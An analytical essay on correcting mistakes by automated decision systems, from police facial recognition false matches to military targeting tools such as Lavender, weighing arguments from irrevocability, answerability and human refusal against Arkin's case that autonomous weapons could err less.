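# Correcting the mistakes of automated decision systems, from civilian uses to lethal targeting

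## What it means to correct an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people or targets, or recommends one to a human who then decides. Police forces use such systems to pick wanted faces out of a crowd, banks to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and armed forces to find people and buildings to attack. All of them make mistakes. People use the word "correction" for several different things, and what correcting a decision involves determines how far one common view holds. On that view, the mistakes of civilian systems are tolerable in a way that those of targeting systems are not, because someone can audit a civilian error afterwards and put it right, whereas nobody can put right a death.

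### Two wrong matches

Live facial recognition turns each face that passes a camera into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a police watchlist. If the similarity score reaches a preset threshold, the software alerts officers, who compare the two images and decide what to do. On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's system near London Bridge station matched a community worker named Shaun Thompson to his brother. Holgate and Farbey (2026), the judges who later heard his case, describe the incident in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The brother was wanted for breach of bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson, so the system had identified the alleged victim as the suspect. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson later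 recalled that when he asked what he was wanted for, they said "that's what we're here to find out" (Ball, 2026). The officers let him go after a photograph of his passport on his phone confirmed his identity.

The Israeli military runs facial recognition at checkpoints in Gaza. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal researcher Emelie Andersin cites whistleblowers who claimed that the software flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, which led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. These errors resemble the one in Thompson's case, but with harsher consequences. The Israeli military has also reportedly used Lavender, a program that scores each Palestinian from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. If face matches feed into Lavender, a false match can help mark a civilian for bombing.

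Andersin does not settle that "if", and she names nobody who was killed because of a false face match. Her account relies largely on press reports with unnamed sources, which are much weaker evidence than a court's findings. The Israeli military said in a reply carried by Fortune (2024) that it does not strike when the expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage. That assurance covers harm to bystanders but does not address mistakes about the target, such as a wrong match.

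### Software that proposes targets and weapons that select them

Lavender is a targeting decision-support system, meaning that it proposes or ranks targets and a human approves the attack. The Mediterranean research institute IEMed (2025) describes it alongside Gospel, which does the same for fixed targets such as buildings. Both produce target profiles, which the military analyses and may then use to carry out strikes, mostly from the air. Analysts reportedly review the proposals before a commander decides. The London system also leaves the decision to a human, since under Metropolitan Police policy an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for an arrest, a search or a detention.

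Once a human activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. It works from sensor data and predefined target characteristics, so the person who activated it may not know precisely which target it will hit, or when or where, as Anews explains. A remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator makes the decisions about targets and force, and some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence. Correction depends on where the last human decision falls. The commander who uses Lavender approves an attack on a particular person and could in principle refuse, while the operator of an autonomous weapon approves only its activation.

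### Reversal, remedy and system repair

Someone who claims to have corrected a mistake may mean any of three things. *Reversal* means the decision no longer stands, as when officers release a man they stopped, a prosecutor drops a charge, or an agency withdraws a debt. *Remedy* is what the person harmed receives, whether restoration, compensation, an apology or mere acknowledgement. *System repair* means the operator has changed the data, software or procedure so that the same mistake does not recur.

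Thompson got some of each. The officers let him go, the police agreed in December 2024 to pay him a settlement, and by then they had raised the threshold for an alert and published a stricter policy. Holgate and Farbey note that the police had decided to review the old policy in March 2024, two months before he sued, so his lawsuit may not be the reason for the new one. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo then challenged the new policy too. The High Court dismissed that claim (*Press Summary*, 2026), and Carlo's organisation, Big Brother Watch, is raising money for an appeal.

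If a wrong match ends in a death, reversal is impossible. An army can strike the name off its list and admit that the dead man was not a militant, but it cannot undo the death. The army also cannot provide a remedy to the person harmed, and anything it pays or says can only go to his relatives. System repair remains fully possible, because an operator can raise a threshold or add a second check after a fatal error just as after a harmless one.

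Even the relatives may receive little. Three weeks before the stop at London Bridge, an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His family says he was standing a few metres from the parked car that the strike hit. As far as anyone knows, a false face match did not cause his death. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the US military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent a letter of condolence almost a year later. His brother says the military paid the family nothing.

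### The chain of correction

Correcting an automated decision takes several steps, and if an early one fails, the later ones usually don't happen. Someone must keep a record of what the system did, and someone must notice the error. Someone must also have the right to challenge the decision, and a reviewer must have both the power and the information to overturn it. The operator then undoes the effect, compensates for the loss and fixes the cause.

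An audit establishes what a system did, why, and how often it is wrong, and it requires a record. The Metropolitan Police's policy requires logs of each deployment, but in the al-Rawi case the record appears to be missing. The chief technology officer of US Central Command had said publicly that machine-learning software helped find the targets for that night's more than 85 strikes. When Airwars asked about this strike, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that AI had played any part, and then that the military had "no way of knowing". Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says they have not so far examined the technology used to choose targets. Common Dreams reports a similar gap in public knowledge about the deadliest strikes on Iran, including the one at Minab. Such gaps are serious because repairing the system is the only form of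 correction still fully possible after a death, and it requires knowing what caused the error.

The person affected by an error can often notice it easily. Thompson, for example, knew that he was not his brother. But a person killed by an error cannot report it, and if the attacker has recorded a civilian as a militant, the death counts as a success until somebody else disputes it. One source Andersin cites said of the targeting in Gaza that "there was no supervising mechanism in place to detect the mistake".

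The right to challenge an automated decision can be narrow even in civilian life. European data protection law grants it only for decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Relatives of someone killed in a strike may have nothing definite to challenge. The letter to al-Rawi's family, for example, did not mention the circumstances of the strike or any procedure that would follow.

A reviewer can have full power to overturn a decision but lack independent information. Facial recognition software flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match for a man who had sold a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the only other investigative step that anyone has identified was a photo lineup. The American Civil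 Liberties Union, which is suing over a similar arrest, points out that the software is designed to return people who resemble the culprit, so a witness who then picks the same face from a lineup confirms little beyond the resemblance. The sheriff's office disputes that facial recognition was the deciding factor. For low-ranking suspects in Gaza, the review before a strike reportedly consisted, in some cases, only of checking that the target was male.

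Richardson's case also shows that reversing a decision can leave much of the harm unrepaired. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. That ended his detention but could not restore the 86 days, and by his account he had meanwhile lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. Money can make up for some of this. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues for a duty to acknowledge and repair the alternatives that a decision has closed off, though it concerns a different setting, people whom AI has guided into failed life choices. It is hard to say what would fulfil such a duty to a father who has lost custody.

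Correcting an automated decision also involves fixing the cause of the mistake. In Britain, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, after facial recognition matched him to footage of a burglar 100 miles away who, Choudhury says, looked about ten years younger. He spent nearly ten hours in custody. The police apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. An officer told him that the matter would not go forward "as part of wider organisational learning", because facial recognition was already under strategic review, according to Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that his face was available for matching because of an earlier mistaken arrest, in 2021. The police had released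 him that time too, but his data stayed in the system.

### The intervention window

A person usually has some time to stop an automated decision before it takes effect. This period is the intervention window. At a London deployment, it opens with the alert and lasts until officers approach. They sometimes use it. Of the 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, four led to no contact with the person.

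The harm of wrongful jailing builds up over time, so the mistake in Richardson's case could still be partly corrected for as long as he was held. Anyone who had checked the time cards on the tenth day would have spared him the remaining 76 days. A late correction of this kind helps less than an early one, but it still helps. Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* describes a roofer who spent 24 hours in custody and appeared in court before he could clear his name. Someone could have corrected the error at each stage. A decision to drop a bomb can be corrected only before impact, and all of the harm comes afterward.

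A long window for correction helps only if someone checks the decision before it closes. Another program, Where's Daddy, reportedly tracked people whom Lavender had flagged until they went home, where the military bombed them. Hours or days may have passed between the flag and the strike, but one source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Whether a person can catch a machine's error that quickly depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. With an autonomous weapon, there may be time to correct an error but nobody checking for one, since no human has to approve the particular strike.

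### False positives and false negatives

All the matching errors described so far are false positives, in which the software reported a match that was not there. A false negative is a match that it missed. The Metropolitan Police raised their threshold for reporting a match from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64 in July 2024. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts, but it must also miss some wanted or missing people whom the lower setting would have caught.

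A false positive rate can be a share of everyone scanned or a share of those flagged, and the two can differ greatly. Between 1 January and 10 September 2024, the London system gave one false alert for every 33,435 faces it scanned, but 2.1 percent of its alerts were false. The ten percent error rate that journalists have reported for Lavender is presumably a share of the people flagged. At that rate, the 37,000 recommendations that Lavender reportedly generated in six weeks would include about 3,700 people wrongly marked.

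False negatives seldom produce a complaint. A wanted man whom the system misses has no reason to object, and a missing teenager and their parents don't know that there was anything to detect. The London system also immediately and automatically deletes the data of everyone it does not match, which is a sensible protection of privacy but prevents anyone from counting the misses later. To measure them, an examiner has to run a test knowing beforehand who will walk past the camera. An operator who learns about errors only from complaints will therefore hear mostly about false positives and be inclined to keep raising the threshold for a match.

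In targeting, a false negative is an enemy fighter whom the system fails to identify. The error harms the people he goes on to attack, who will rarely be able to trace their injuries to it.

### Contestability and recourse

A person who faces an unfavourable decision can argue that it was wrong and try to get it revoked, or accept it and change their circumstances to get a better decision next time. Researchers call the first option contestability and the second recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Contestability is adversarial and concerns a past decision. Recourse concerns a future decision, on the assumption that the past one was sound and that the advice about what to change is honest.

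One example is a program that filters job applicants. A rejected applicant has recourse if she is told that one more internship would have won her an interview. Learning that she would have got the interview had she been white gives her grounds to contest the decision. These two kinds of information barely overlap, because recourse requires features that a person can change, while grounds for contesting often involve features she can't change, such as race or age.

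What should count as enough to overturn a decision? Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, approach this formally. Let *y* be the fact that the decision-maker cares about, for instance whether a student cheated (1) or did not (0). The correct decision simply equals *y*. But *y* is hidden, so the system estimates a probability *p* from recorded features *x*, and decides 1 whenever *p*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *τ*, which expresses how much risk of error the decision-maker accepts. Three kinds of evidence can then defeat the result:

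- some of the recorded features are wrong, and the right values would change the decision;
- other models, equally well supported, give a different answer for this person;
- there is further evidence, outside *x*, that would tip the decision if the decision-maker took it into account.

Thompson's passport photograph belongs to the last kind. Because brothers look alike, the software may have measured the two faces accurately, but the decision was still wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor makes, on average, no more wrong decisions when it takes extra evidence into account than when it ignores it. This is a good reason to let people submit such evidence.

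Huang and Grote observe that a person contesting a decision has to detect the error, whereas developers and authorities have to show that the system as a whole is reliable. Evidence of overall reliability doesn't establish that a particular decision was correct. A 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory put the London system's rate of false matches at 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 faces, yet at the same threshold the system mistook Thompson for his brother. To ease the burden on the person affected, Huang and Grote would require only evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, and leave proof that the decision should be overturned to a later stage. They set aside cases in which a human makes the final decision on a machine's advice, because the person affected would then need to know how the human used the advice. Police matches and Lavender's proposals are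 both such cases.

Both ideas assume that the person affected learns of the decision in time to respond. People flagged by Lavender are not told, so they cannot contest the score before a strike, and those killed cannot contest it afterwards. For recourse, civilians would need advice even earlier about which habits raise a score. Lavender reportedly relies on communication patterns, names and nicknames, and devices that militants once used. A military has reason to keep such a list secret, because militants would follow the advice too.

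## The argument that killing cannot be delegated because it cannot be remedied

Officers can release a man whom they wrongly stopped, but an army can do nothing for a man whom it wrongly bombed. A common moral argument against letting machines decide whom to kill starts from this difference. It runs as follows:

1. Any process for deciding whom to kill will sometimes pick the wrong person.
2. Whoever imposes a grave harm must be able to remedy it if it turns out to be wrongful.
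3. Nobody can remedy a wrongful death for the person who died.
4. So nobody may leave the decision to kill to a process that cannot answer for its mistakes.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. Humans can't restore the dead either, so the premises apply equally to a human soldier and seem to forbid anyone to kill. To reach a conclusion about machines in particular, a defender of the argument has to add that when remedy is impossible, only someone who can answer for a wrongful death may decide to kill, and that a machine can't answer for anything. Without these added premises, the argument shows at most that a mistaken killing is an especially bad kind of mistake.

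### Irrevocability and the death penalty

Judges and philosophers developed the idea that finality matters while debating capital punishment. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the death sentences before it were cruel and unusual punishment. Each of the five justices in the majority wrote a separate opinion. Stewart called the penalty "unique in its total irrevocability", and Brennan wrote that "the finality of death precludes relief". But Stewart found it unnecessary to decide whether a state may ever execute anyone.

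North Carolina then made death the mandatory sentence for first-degree murder. Four years after *Furman*, the Court struck that law down in *Woodson v. North Carolina*, a case about men who had taken part in an armed robbery of a convenience store in which the cashier died. Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens reasoned that because death differs in kind from any prison term, courts need greater reliability in deciding that it is the right punishment in a particular case. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Mandatory Death Sentences Are Struck Down*, the absolute nature of the punishment was one reason juries had to be free to weigh the circumstances and choose a lesser penalty.

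In *Woodson*, then, the Court responded to the irrevocability of execution by demanding better procedure rather than banning the death penalty. A mandatory death sentence resembles an autonomous weapon in that someone fixes the criteria in advance and everyone who meets them gets the same treatment, whatever else is true of them. This would be a reason to object to such a weapon even if its sensors never misread anything. However, a court judges what a defendant has done, whereas the laws of war generally allow a soldier to kill an enemy combatant simply for being one, regardless of mitigating circumstances. The comparison is therefore most useful on the question of whether someone is a combatant at all, which is where the reported errors in Gaza occurred.

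Benjamin Yost, a philosopher at Cornell University, thinks irrevocability does justify a ban on executions. His book *Against Capital Punishment* (2019) rests on what he calls the principle of remedy, that legal institutions must fix their mistakes. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why he needs the principle. Everyone knows we can't resurrect the unjustly executed, but we can't tell from that alone how much it should count against, say, giving murderers what they deserve. Yost leaves open whether some murderers deserve death. In *May We Execute Even the Worst Murderers?* (2024), on the Blog of the APA, he writes that his criticism succeeds "even if the penalty is morally respectable".

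Yost (2023) sets out the full argument in *The Impermissibility of Execution*, starting from uncertainty. Even when a trial leaves no visible room for doubt, the court can't tell at sentencing whether its verdict rests on a coerced confession, a falsified laboratory result or a juror's misunderstanding of "reasonable doubt". Yost calls this higher-order uncertainty and thinks every capital case involves it. Between 1989 and 2022, DNA evidence exonerated 375 people convicted in the United States, 21 of whom had been on death row. More than half of those wrongly convicted of murder had confessed.

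Suppose a judge is unsure what sentence would be proportionate and might miss it by the same amount in either direction. Yost grants that both errors are equally disproportionate. But too harsh a sentence also breaks a second rule, that a state with two ways of reaching a legitimate goal must choose the less invasive one. Overpunishing therefore involves two wrongs and underpunishing only one, so an uncertain judge should risk being too lenient rather than too harsh.

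Without some limit, this reasoning would rule out prison sentences altogether. If ten years is a safer sentence for a carjacker than twelve, then eight is safer than ten, and so on down to nothing. Yost sets the limit by appealing to remedy. A state that discovers an error can free and compensate a prisoner, so a judge may run some risk of overpunishing in order to give offenders what they deserve. With an execution, no later remedy offsets that risk, so the judge should choose the more lenient sentence.

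The simplest version of the argument in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment* (Yost, 2011) is that legal institutions should abolish penalties that can't be corrected, unless no sufficiently similar penalty exists. A judge can impose a life sentence instead of death, but a soldier under fire may have no comparable option. When a milder option does exist, such as capturing a suspect or waiting for a better identification, it is an alternative to killing by a human as well as by a machine. Replacing an autonomous weapon with a human gunner does not make the resulting death any easier to remedy. Applied to armed conflict, Yost's reasoning therefore supports restraint in killing by anyone and gives no special reason to object to machines.

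The principle of remedy also may not bind an army fighting abroad. Yost derives it from the duties of liberal states toward the citizens they coerce, whose control over their own lives the law is supposed to protect. An army bombing another country doesn't obviously have that relationship with the people there. It may owe them just as much, but showing this would take a further argument about what states owe foreigners.

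### Lost years and lost lives

Another philosopher, Michael Davis (1984), disputed the contrast between death and prison in *Is the Death Penalty Irrevocable?*. He pointed out that nobody can recreate the life a prisoner would have had. If revoking a punishment means putting the person back where he was before it, then prison is as irrevocable as death. Jalil Richardson, for example, cannot get back the 86 days he spent in jail.

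Perhaps revoking a punishment only means making up for it, which Davis called substantial revocability. According to Yost, Davis's test requires the state either to do all it can to compensate the victim, provided that this is far from negligible, or to do enough that the victim would say it made the punishment worth it. A wrongly imprisoned person can receive such compensation. Davis claims that a wrongly executed person can too, because the state can clear his name and pay his estate.

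Yost offers an example that makes compensating the dead seem less absurd. A single father with an incurable disease works two menial jobs, hoping to send his daughter to college. The state executes him for a crime he didn't commit, later discovers his innocence, and pays a million dollars into his estate, which his daughter inherits. The one thing he lived for has gone better than he could have managed himself, and it would not have been irrational for him to accept this bargain in advance.

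A critic may ask who receives the benefit, since the father no longer exists, and how a payment today could benefit the man he was last year. Yost finds the best answer in the work of the philosopher George Pitcher, who holds that an event can harm someone by defeating what he cares about, without changing anything inside him. If a man's son dies in a plane crash thousands of miles away, the man is worse off as soon as it happens, even before he hears of it. In the same way, the payment could benefit the father while he was alive by making it true that his plan for his daughter would succeed, and it wouldn't have to cause anything in the past to do so.

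This theory of benefit is controversial. Sudarshan points out in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment and Active Voluntary Euthanasia* that it has the odd consequence of making whether a state may execute a person depend on whether he has interests that survive him. The state would be allowed to execute a devoted father but not a loner with no family or projects, which seems to get the point of punishment wrong. An army that paid a dead man's family could face a similar problem, because it would have compensated some of its victims but not others who were wronged just as badly.

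Yost has a better answer, which doesn't depend on whether the dead can be compensated. He accepts for the sake of argument that the money counts as compensation, but denies that compensation is enough. If a state pays a wrongly convicted man handsomely but keeps him in his cell, it has not revoked his punishment. To do that, it must also give him back control over his life, by which Yost means the ordinary ability to direct one's actions towards one's own aims. A released prisoner regains some of that control, even if he has lost his job and most of his friends, while an executed man regains none.

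Davis warned against making too much of "walking about, doing day labor, or falling asleep in a dingy room", and he was right that mere release can be a poor remedy. But Yost claims only that revocation is impossible without release, not that release repairs all the damage. That claim is enough to restore a real difference between prison and death.

Some non-lethal harms are irrevocable too, though. Yost concedes that prolonged isolation and torture can destroy a person's mind so thoroughly that release no longer gives him back control. He mentions José Padilla, an American whom the government held as an enemy combatant. A forensic psychologist who examined Padilla for 22 hours described the destruction of a human being's mind. If irrevocability is a reason to keep machines from making a decision, it also applies to decisions with these consequences.

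Davis also proposed replacing the contrast he rejected with one that suits weapons better. In his view, the two penalties differ mainly in how long officials have to discover an error and cancel the sentence. His revised principle is that fallible beings should not, all else equal, use a penalty that makes correcting an error less likely than an alternative would. Unlike the claim that death is irrevocable, this principle allows for degrees, so it can distinguish one way of killing from another. If a commander approves a named target a day before the strike, colleagues have a day to discover that the name is wrong and prevent the death, but they have almost no time if a weapon selects a person and fires within seconds.

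The qualification "all else equal" matters because a slow process that leaves plenty of time for correction may also produce more mistakes to correct. Extra time also makes correction more likely only if someone uses it to check.

### What critics of autonomous weapons argue

Several of the best-known arguments against autonomous weapons hardly rely on the finality of death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought nobody could be held responsible for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon, because the programmer and the commander can't foresee or control what it will do, and punishing the machine would make no sense. His argument doesn't require that the dead be beyond remedy, but it supplies the premise that the irrevocability argument lacks, a reason why a process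 that can't be held responsible for a death must not cause one.

Christof Heyns, the South African lawyer who served as the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, came closer to an argument from remedy. Human rights law protects life and gives victims a right to an effective remedy. Heyns considered accountability part of protecting life, so in his view a state violates the right to life again if it fails to hold anyone to account for an unlawful killing. In 2013 he told the UN Human Rights Council that using a weapon should count as unlawful if no one can be held responsible for its effects.

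Yost and Heyns use the word "remedy" for different things. Yost requires a remedy to reach the person wronged, so he thinks a wrongful execution has none. Human rights lawyers count an investigation, a prosecution and reparations to the family as remedies for a killing. In their sense of the word, the premise that a wrongful death can't be remedied is false, or at least exaggerated. Heyns worried that autonomous weapons would take away remedies of this kind. That objection is more precise than the objection that death is final, and whether it holds depends on who can be identified and prosecuted after a particular strike.

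Other advocates of a ban argue from due process. A defendant in court has the right to question both the rules and their application to him, and to appeal to another person's understanding. The laws of war also require judgement. To decide whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, for example, a soldier must consider how much harm the civilian's act is likely to do, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether the civilian intends it to help one side against the other. These advocates conclude that a person must make an informed decision before each use of lethal force. Even if a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, they would let it advise soldiers but not replace them.

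The due process argument is about how people should make a decision, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone can reverse the result. Its supporters have suggested that it might extend to automated arrests, deportations, evictions and refusals of health care. Someone who wants to object to automated evictions may welcome the extension, but if due process also rules out delegating decisions that a court can reverse, such as evictions, it doesn't explain why killing in particular can't be delegated.

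The analogy with a trial also fails in an important way, because a man in a gunsight, unlike a defendant, usually can't speak in his own defence. Putting a human behind the gun doesn't give him a hearing. At best he gets the shooter's private deliberation, which may be valuable but is much less than what lawyers call due process.

### Human killing is just as final

The main objection to the irrevocability argument is that every killing is irreversible, whoever or whatever carries it out. Sudarshan's paper helps make this precise, although it is about euthanasia, not weapons. He reconstructs the case against capital punishment in four premises: execution is irrevocable; when fallible creatures use it, there is always a chance, given what they know, that they are acting wrongly; they therefore risk doing an irrevocable wrong; and nobody ought to take such a risk.

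Sudarshan then applies the same argument to active voluntary euthanasia, in which a doctor kills a patient who has asked to die. Doctors and review boards can be mistaken about whether a patient's consent is valid. Mental illness may have distorted her judgement, or her family may have made her feel like a burden. If they are wrong, her death can no more be undone than the execution of an innocent convict. So the argument works against both practices or against neither, and anyone who uses it to oppose the death penalty but ignores it when defending euthanasia is inconsistent. Sudarshan takes no position on how to resolve the inconsistency.

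The same replacement works for a soldier who shoots a man he takes for an enemy. The shot is irrevocable and the soldier is fallible, so he risks doing an irrevocable wrong, and under the last premise he must not fire. Belonging to an institution with rules and officers would not exempt him. Sudarshan considers a similar reply about courts and doctors, and answers that the argument applies to whichever individual carries out the act.

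A pacifist can accept this result. Anyone else has to give up the premise that a chance of irrevocable wrongdoing is always decisive, and there is good reason to, since holding fire can also be irreversible. If a sentry wrongly decides that an approaching attacker is harmless, the people he is guarding may die, and nobody can make that up to them either. When both options risk an irrevocable wrong, a rule against taking such risks forbids both.

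Sudarshan builds the premise from a weaker claim, that the chance of an irrevocable wrong is one reason against acting. He then describes two ways to make that reason conclusive. One is to hold all other considerations equal, and the other is to argue that revocable acts are generally better. Both are more plausible in a courtroom, where the prisoner is already in custody and can do little further harm, than on a battlefield. For the sentry, other considerations are not equal and neither choice is revocable.

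Many targeted strikes, including the reported bombings of suspects at home in Gaza, fall between the sentry's case and the executioner's. A man asleep in his house may be planning an attack, but he is not carrying one out, and an army that isn't sure of his identity can often wait and check. The comparison with execution therefore has some force as a reason against bombing him on weak evidence, but that reason is just as strong when an officer approves the strike as when a machine launches it.

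So the objection succeeds against the simple argument. Irreversibility makes errors in killing worse and gives everyone a reason for caution, but it doesn't distinguish a human decision from a machine's. A critic must identify something that people can contribute to a decision to kill and machines can't. The candidates are deliberation before the attack, answerability after it, and the chance to refuse at the last moment.

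### Deliberation

A person can deliberate about whether to kill someone, and the added premise could require such deliberation whenever the result is final. If deliberation is valuable because it catches mistakes, the case for requiring it is empirical, and would be undermined by a machine that made fewer mistakes without deliberating, as some defenders of these weapons claim they eventually will. Error rates are irrelevant if deliberation is instead valuable in itself, because nobody should die without another person having considered his life.

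The second view sets a test that much ordinary killing in war would fail. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell at enemy positions. He doesn't know who will die, or whether anyone will, and the soldier who does die merely happened to be where the shell landed. NATO's bomber pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet, received coordinates, released their bombs and went home. Leveringhaus concludes that either all of these forms of killing threaten human dignity or none does.

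That choice seems too stark. The operator doesn't consider each victim, but he or whoever gives him the order decides to fire at a particular position at a particular time, and could take account of a column of refugees on the road. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon for a day may not have considered any of the places where it will attack. This is a difference of degree, but it has some importance.

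Deliberation also takes time, training and information. Someone who has to approve many targets in quick succession, with no way to check them, does little more than sign off on them. If deliberation makes a human decision to kill acceptable, then the reported 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets were not acceptable either, even though a human made each one.

### Answerability

Nobody can give a dead man a remedy, but somebody can explain what happened, apologise, stand trial or resign. Although this doesn't help him, it matters to his relatives and may protect the next person by exposing what went wrong. A machine can't do any of these things, which is why Sparrow's argument looks like the natural way to complete the argument from irrevocability.

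Leveringhaus thinks that the responsibility gap "can be debunked relatively easily". He distinguishes responsibility for what has already happened from responsibility for supervising something in future, and observes that a gap in one need not mean a gap in the other. He also questions whether anyone must be responsible for a killing for it to be permissible. On one influential view, permissibility depends on whether the person killed had made himself liable to attack by posing an unjust threat, so a killing could be permissible even if nobody can answer for it.

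Neither point helps much when the victim wasn't liable to attack, which is when correction matters. Leveringhaus has a stronger reply. The people who deploy an autonomous weapon may not know that it will hit a particular house, but they know that it behaves unpredictably, and they choose to expose others to that risk. They can be held responsible for that choice, and if it was reckless, they deserve blame for what followed.

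Suppose instead that a commander tests the weapon carefully and uses it in a nearly empty area, but it still kills a family. Perhaps nobody is to blame. The same can be true when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake, so the absence of blame doesn't set machines apart. The soldier can at least tell an investigator what he saw and why he fired. For an equivalent account of the weapon's attack, investigators would need good records and someone able to interpret them. Armies could require both. Armies can also lack good records when humans make the decisions, as the al-Rawi case suggests.

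States can also answer for deaths. Leveringhaus cites Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage. The United States paid compensation to those affected, even though Bales had acted outside the chain of command. A state could pay for its machines' errors in the same way. But prosecutors also charged Bales with murdering seventeen civilians, and it would be pointless to charge a weapon. If an autonomous weapon killed members of a family, their relatives might be compensated without anyone being tried, unless the law made a particular commander answerable for whatever the weapon did. The need for someone to answer for such deaths is therefore a good reason to demand such a law and the records to enforce it, but it would justify a complete ban only if no such arrangement could work.

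### The chance to refuse

Leveringhaus himself prefers an argument from human agency. Soldiers have often held their fire even under orders to shoot. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a target that fits its instructions, it attacks with nobody there to reconsider. This removes what Leveringhaus calls the ability to revise a decision to kill.

Of the three repairs, this one is most closely connected to finality. If nobody can undo a killing, it matters more that somebody can call it off beforehand. The repair also fits Davis's revised principle, since removing the last person able to stop an attack makes it less likely that anyone will correct a mistake in time. Leveringhaus asks how an operator would regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas, and whether it might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. If the operator can't reach the submarine, nobody can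 stop it even after learning of the mistake.

A soldier may refuse to fire for two different reasons. He may notice that something is wrong, for instance that the supposed gunman is carrying a shovel, or he may see that the man is a legitimate target and spare him out of pity. Leveringhaus emphasizes pity and mercy, because a killing can be permissible and still be undesirable. A machine can't show mercy, but a soldier who spares a legitimate target isn't correcting an error, so his mercy, though admirable, doesn't support an argument about mistakes.

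That argument depends on the ability to notice errors, which is less clearly unique to people. Engineers can program a weapon to abort when it detects particular warning signs. A human may recognise signs that no engineer thought of, but may also be tired, frightened or inclined to trust what the screen shows. Some people in the process also have no real opportunity to refuse. Leveringhaus admits that an operator who is supposed to override a weapon may have a "vanishingly small" ability to do so in practice.

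He also accepts that the loss of human agency can be outweighed. An enemy combatant has no right to a killer who might relent, so autonomous weapons could be justified if they greatly reduced the number of deaths. In his view, the gains would have to be large, and the weapons' defenders bear the burden of proof.

A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. Because nobody can make amends to the victim of a wrongful killing, someone with enough time and information to notice a mistake should be able to stop the attack until shortly before impact, and someone should have to answer for the attack afterwards. A submarine that its operator cannot reach fails that standard, as does an officer's approval of a bombing after 20 seconds. A weapon that selects its own targets under close and effective supervision might meet it.

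## The argument that fewer mistakes matter more than reversible ones

A rule that someone must be able to stop an attack until shortly before impact could itself lead to innocent deaths. An army might have to choose between a supervised weapon, which an officer can call off at any moment, and an unsupervised one, which nobody can recall after launch. In this example, the supervised weapon still kills thirty civilians by mistake in every thousand attacks, while the unsupervised one kills fifteen. Someone who judges a system by the harm that remains after any correction will choose the unsupervised weapon, because the deaths are irreversible either way and it causes fewer.

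These figures are invented, but several writers expect real weapons to have a similar advantage one day, and some think armies would then have a duty to use them.

### The case from human failings

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, begins his argument with how soldiers behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. The survey also found that 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. This matters for correction because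 an error will not be investigated if every witness conceals it.

Arkin expects robots to do better for several reasons. A soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot to protect himself. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold its fire when in doubt. It doesn't get angry or frightened, and it may carry radar that penetrates walls. It also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this helps explain why the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

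These failings alone do not show that robots will kill fewer innocents. The survey measured attitudes and mistreatment, and provides little evidence of how often soldiers kill the wrong person. Arkin also lists motives for killing civilians, including revenge, collective punishment and eliminating people who might later fight, and observes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But armies sometimes adopt these motives as policy, and a robot will carry out the resulting orders without feeling any hatred, perhaps more dependably than a soldier who might refuse.

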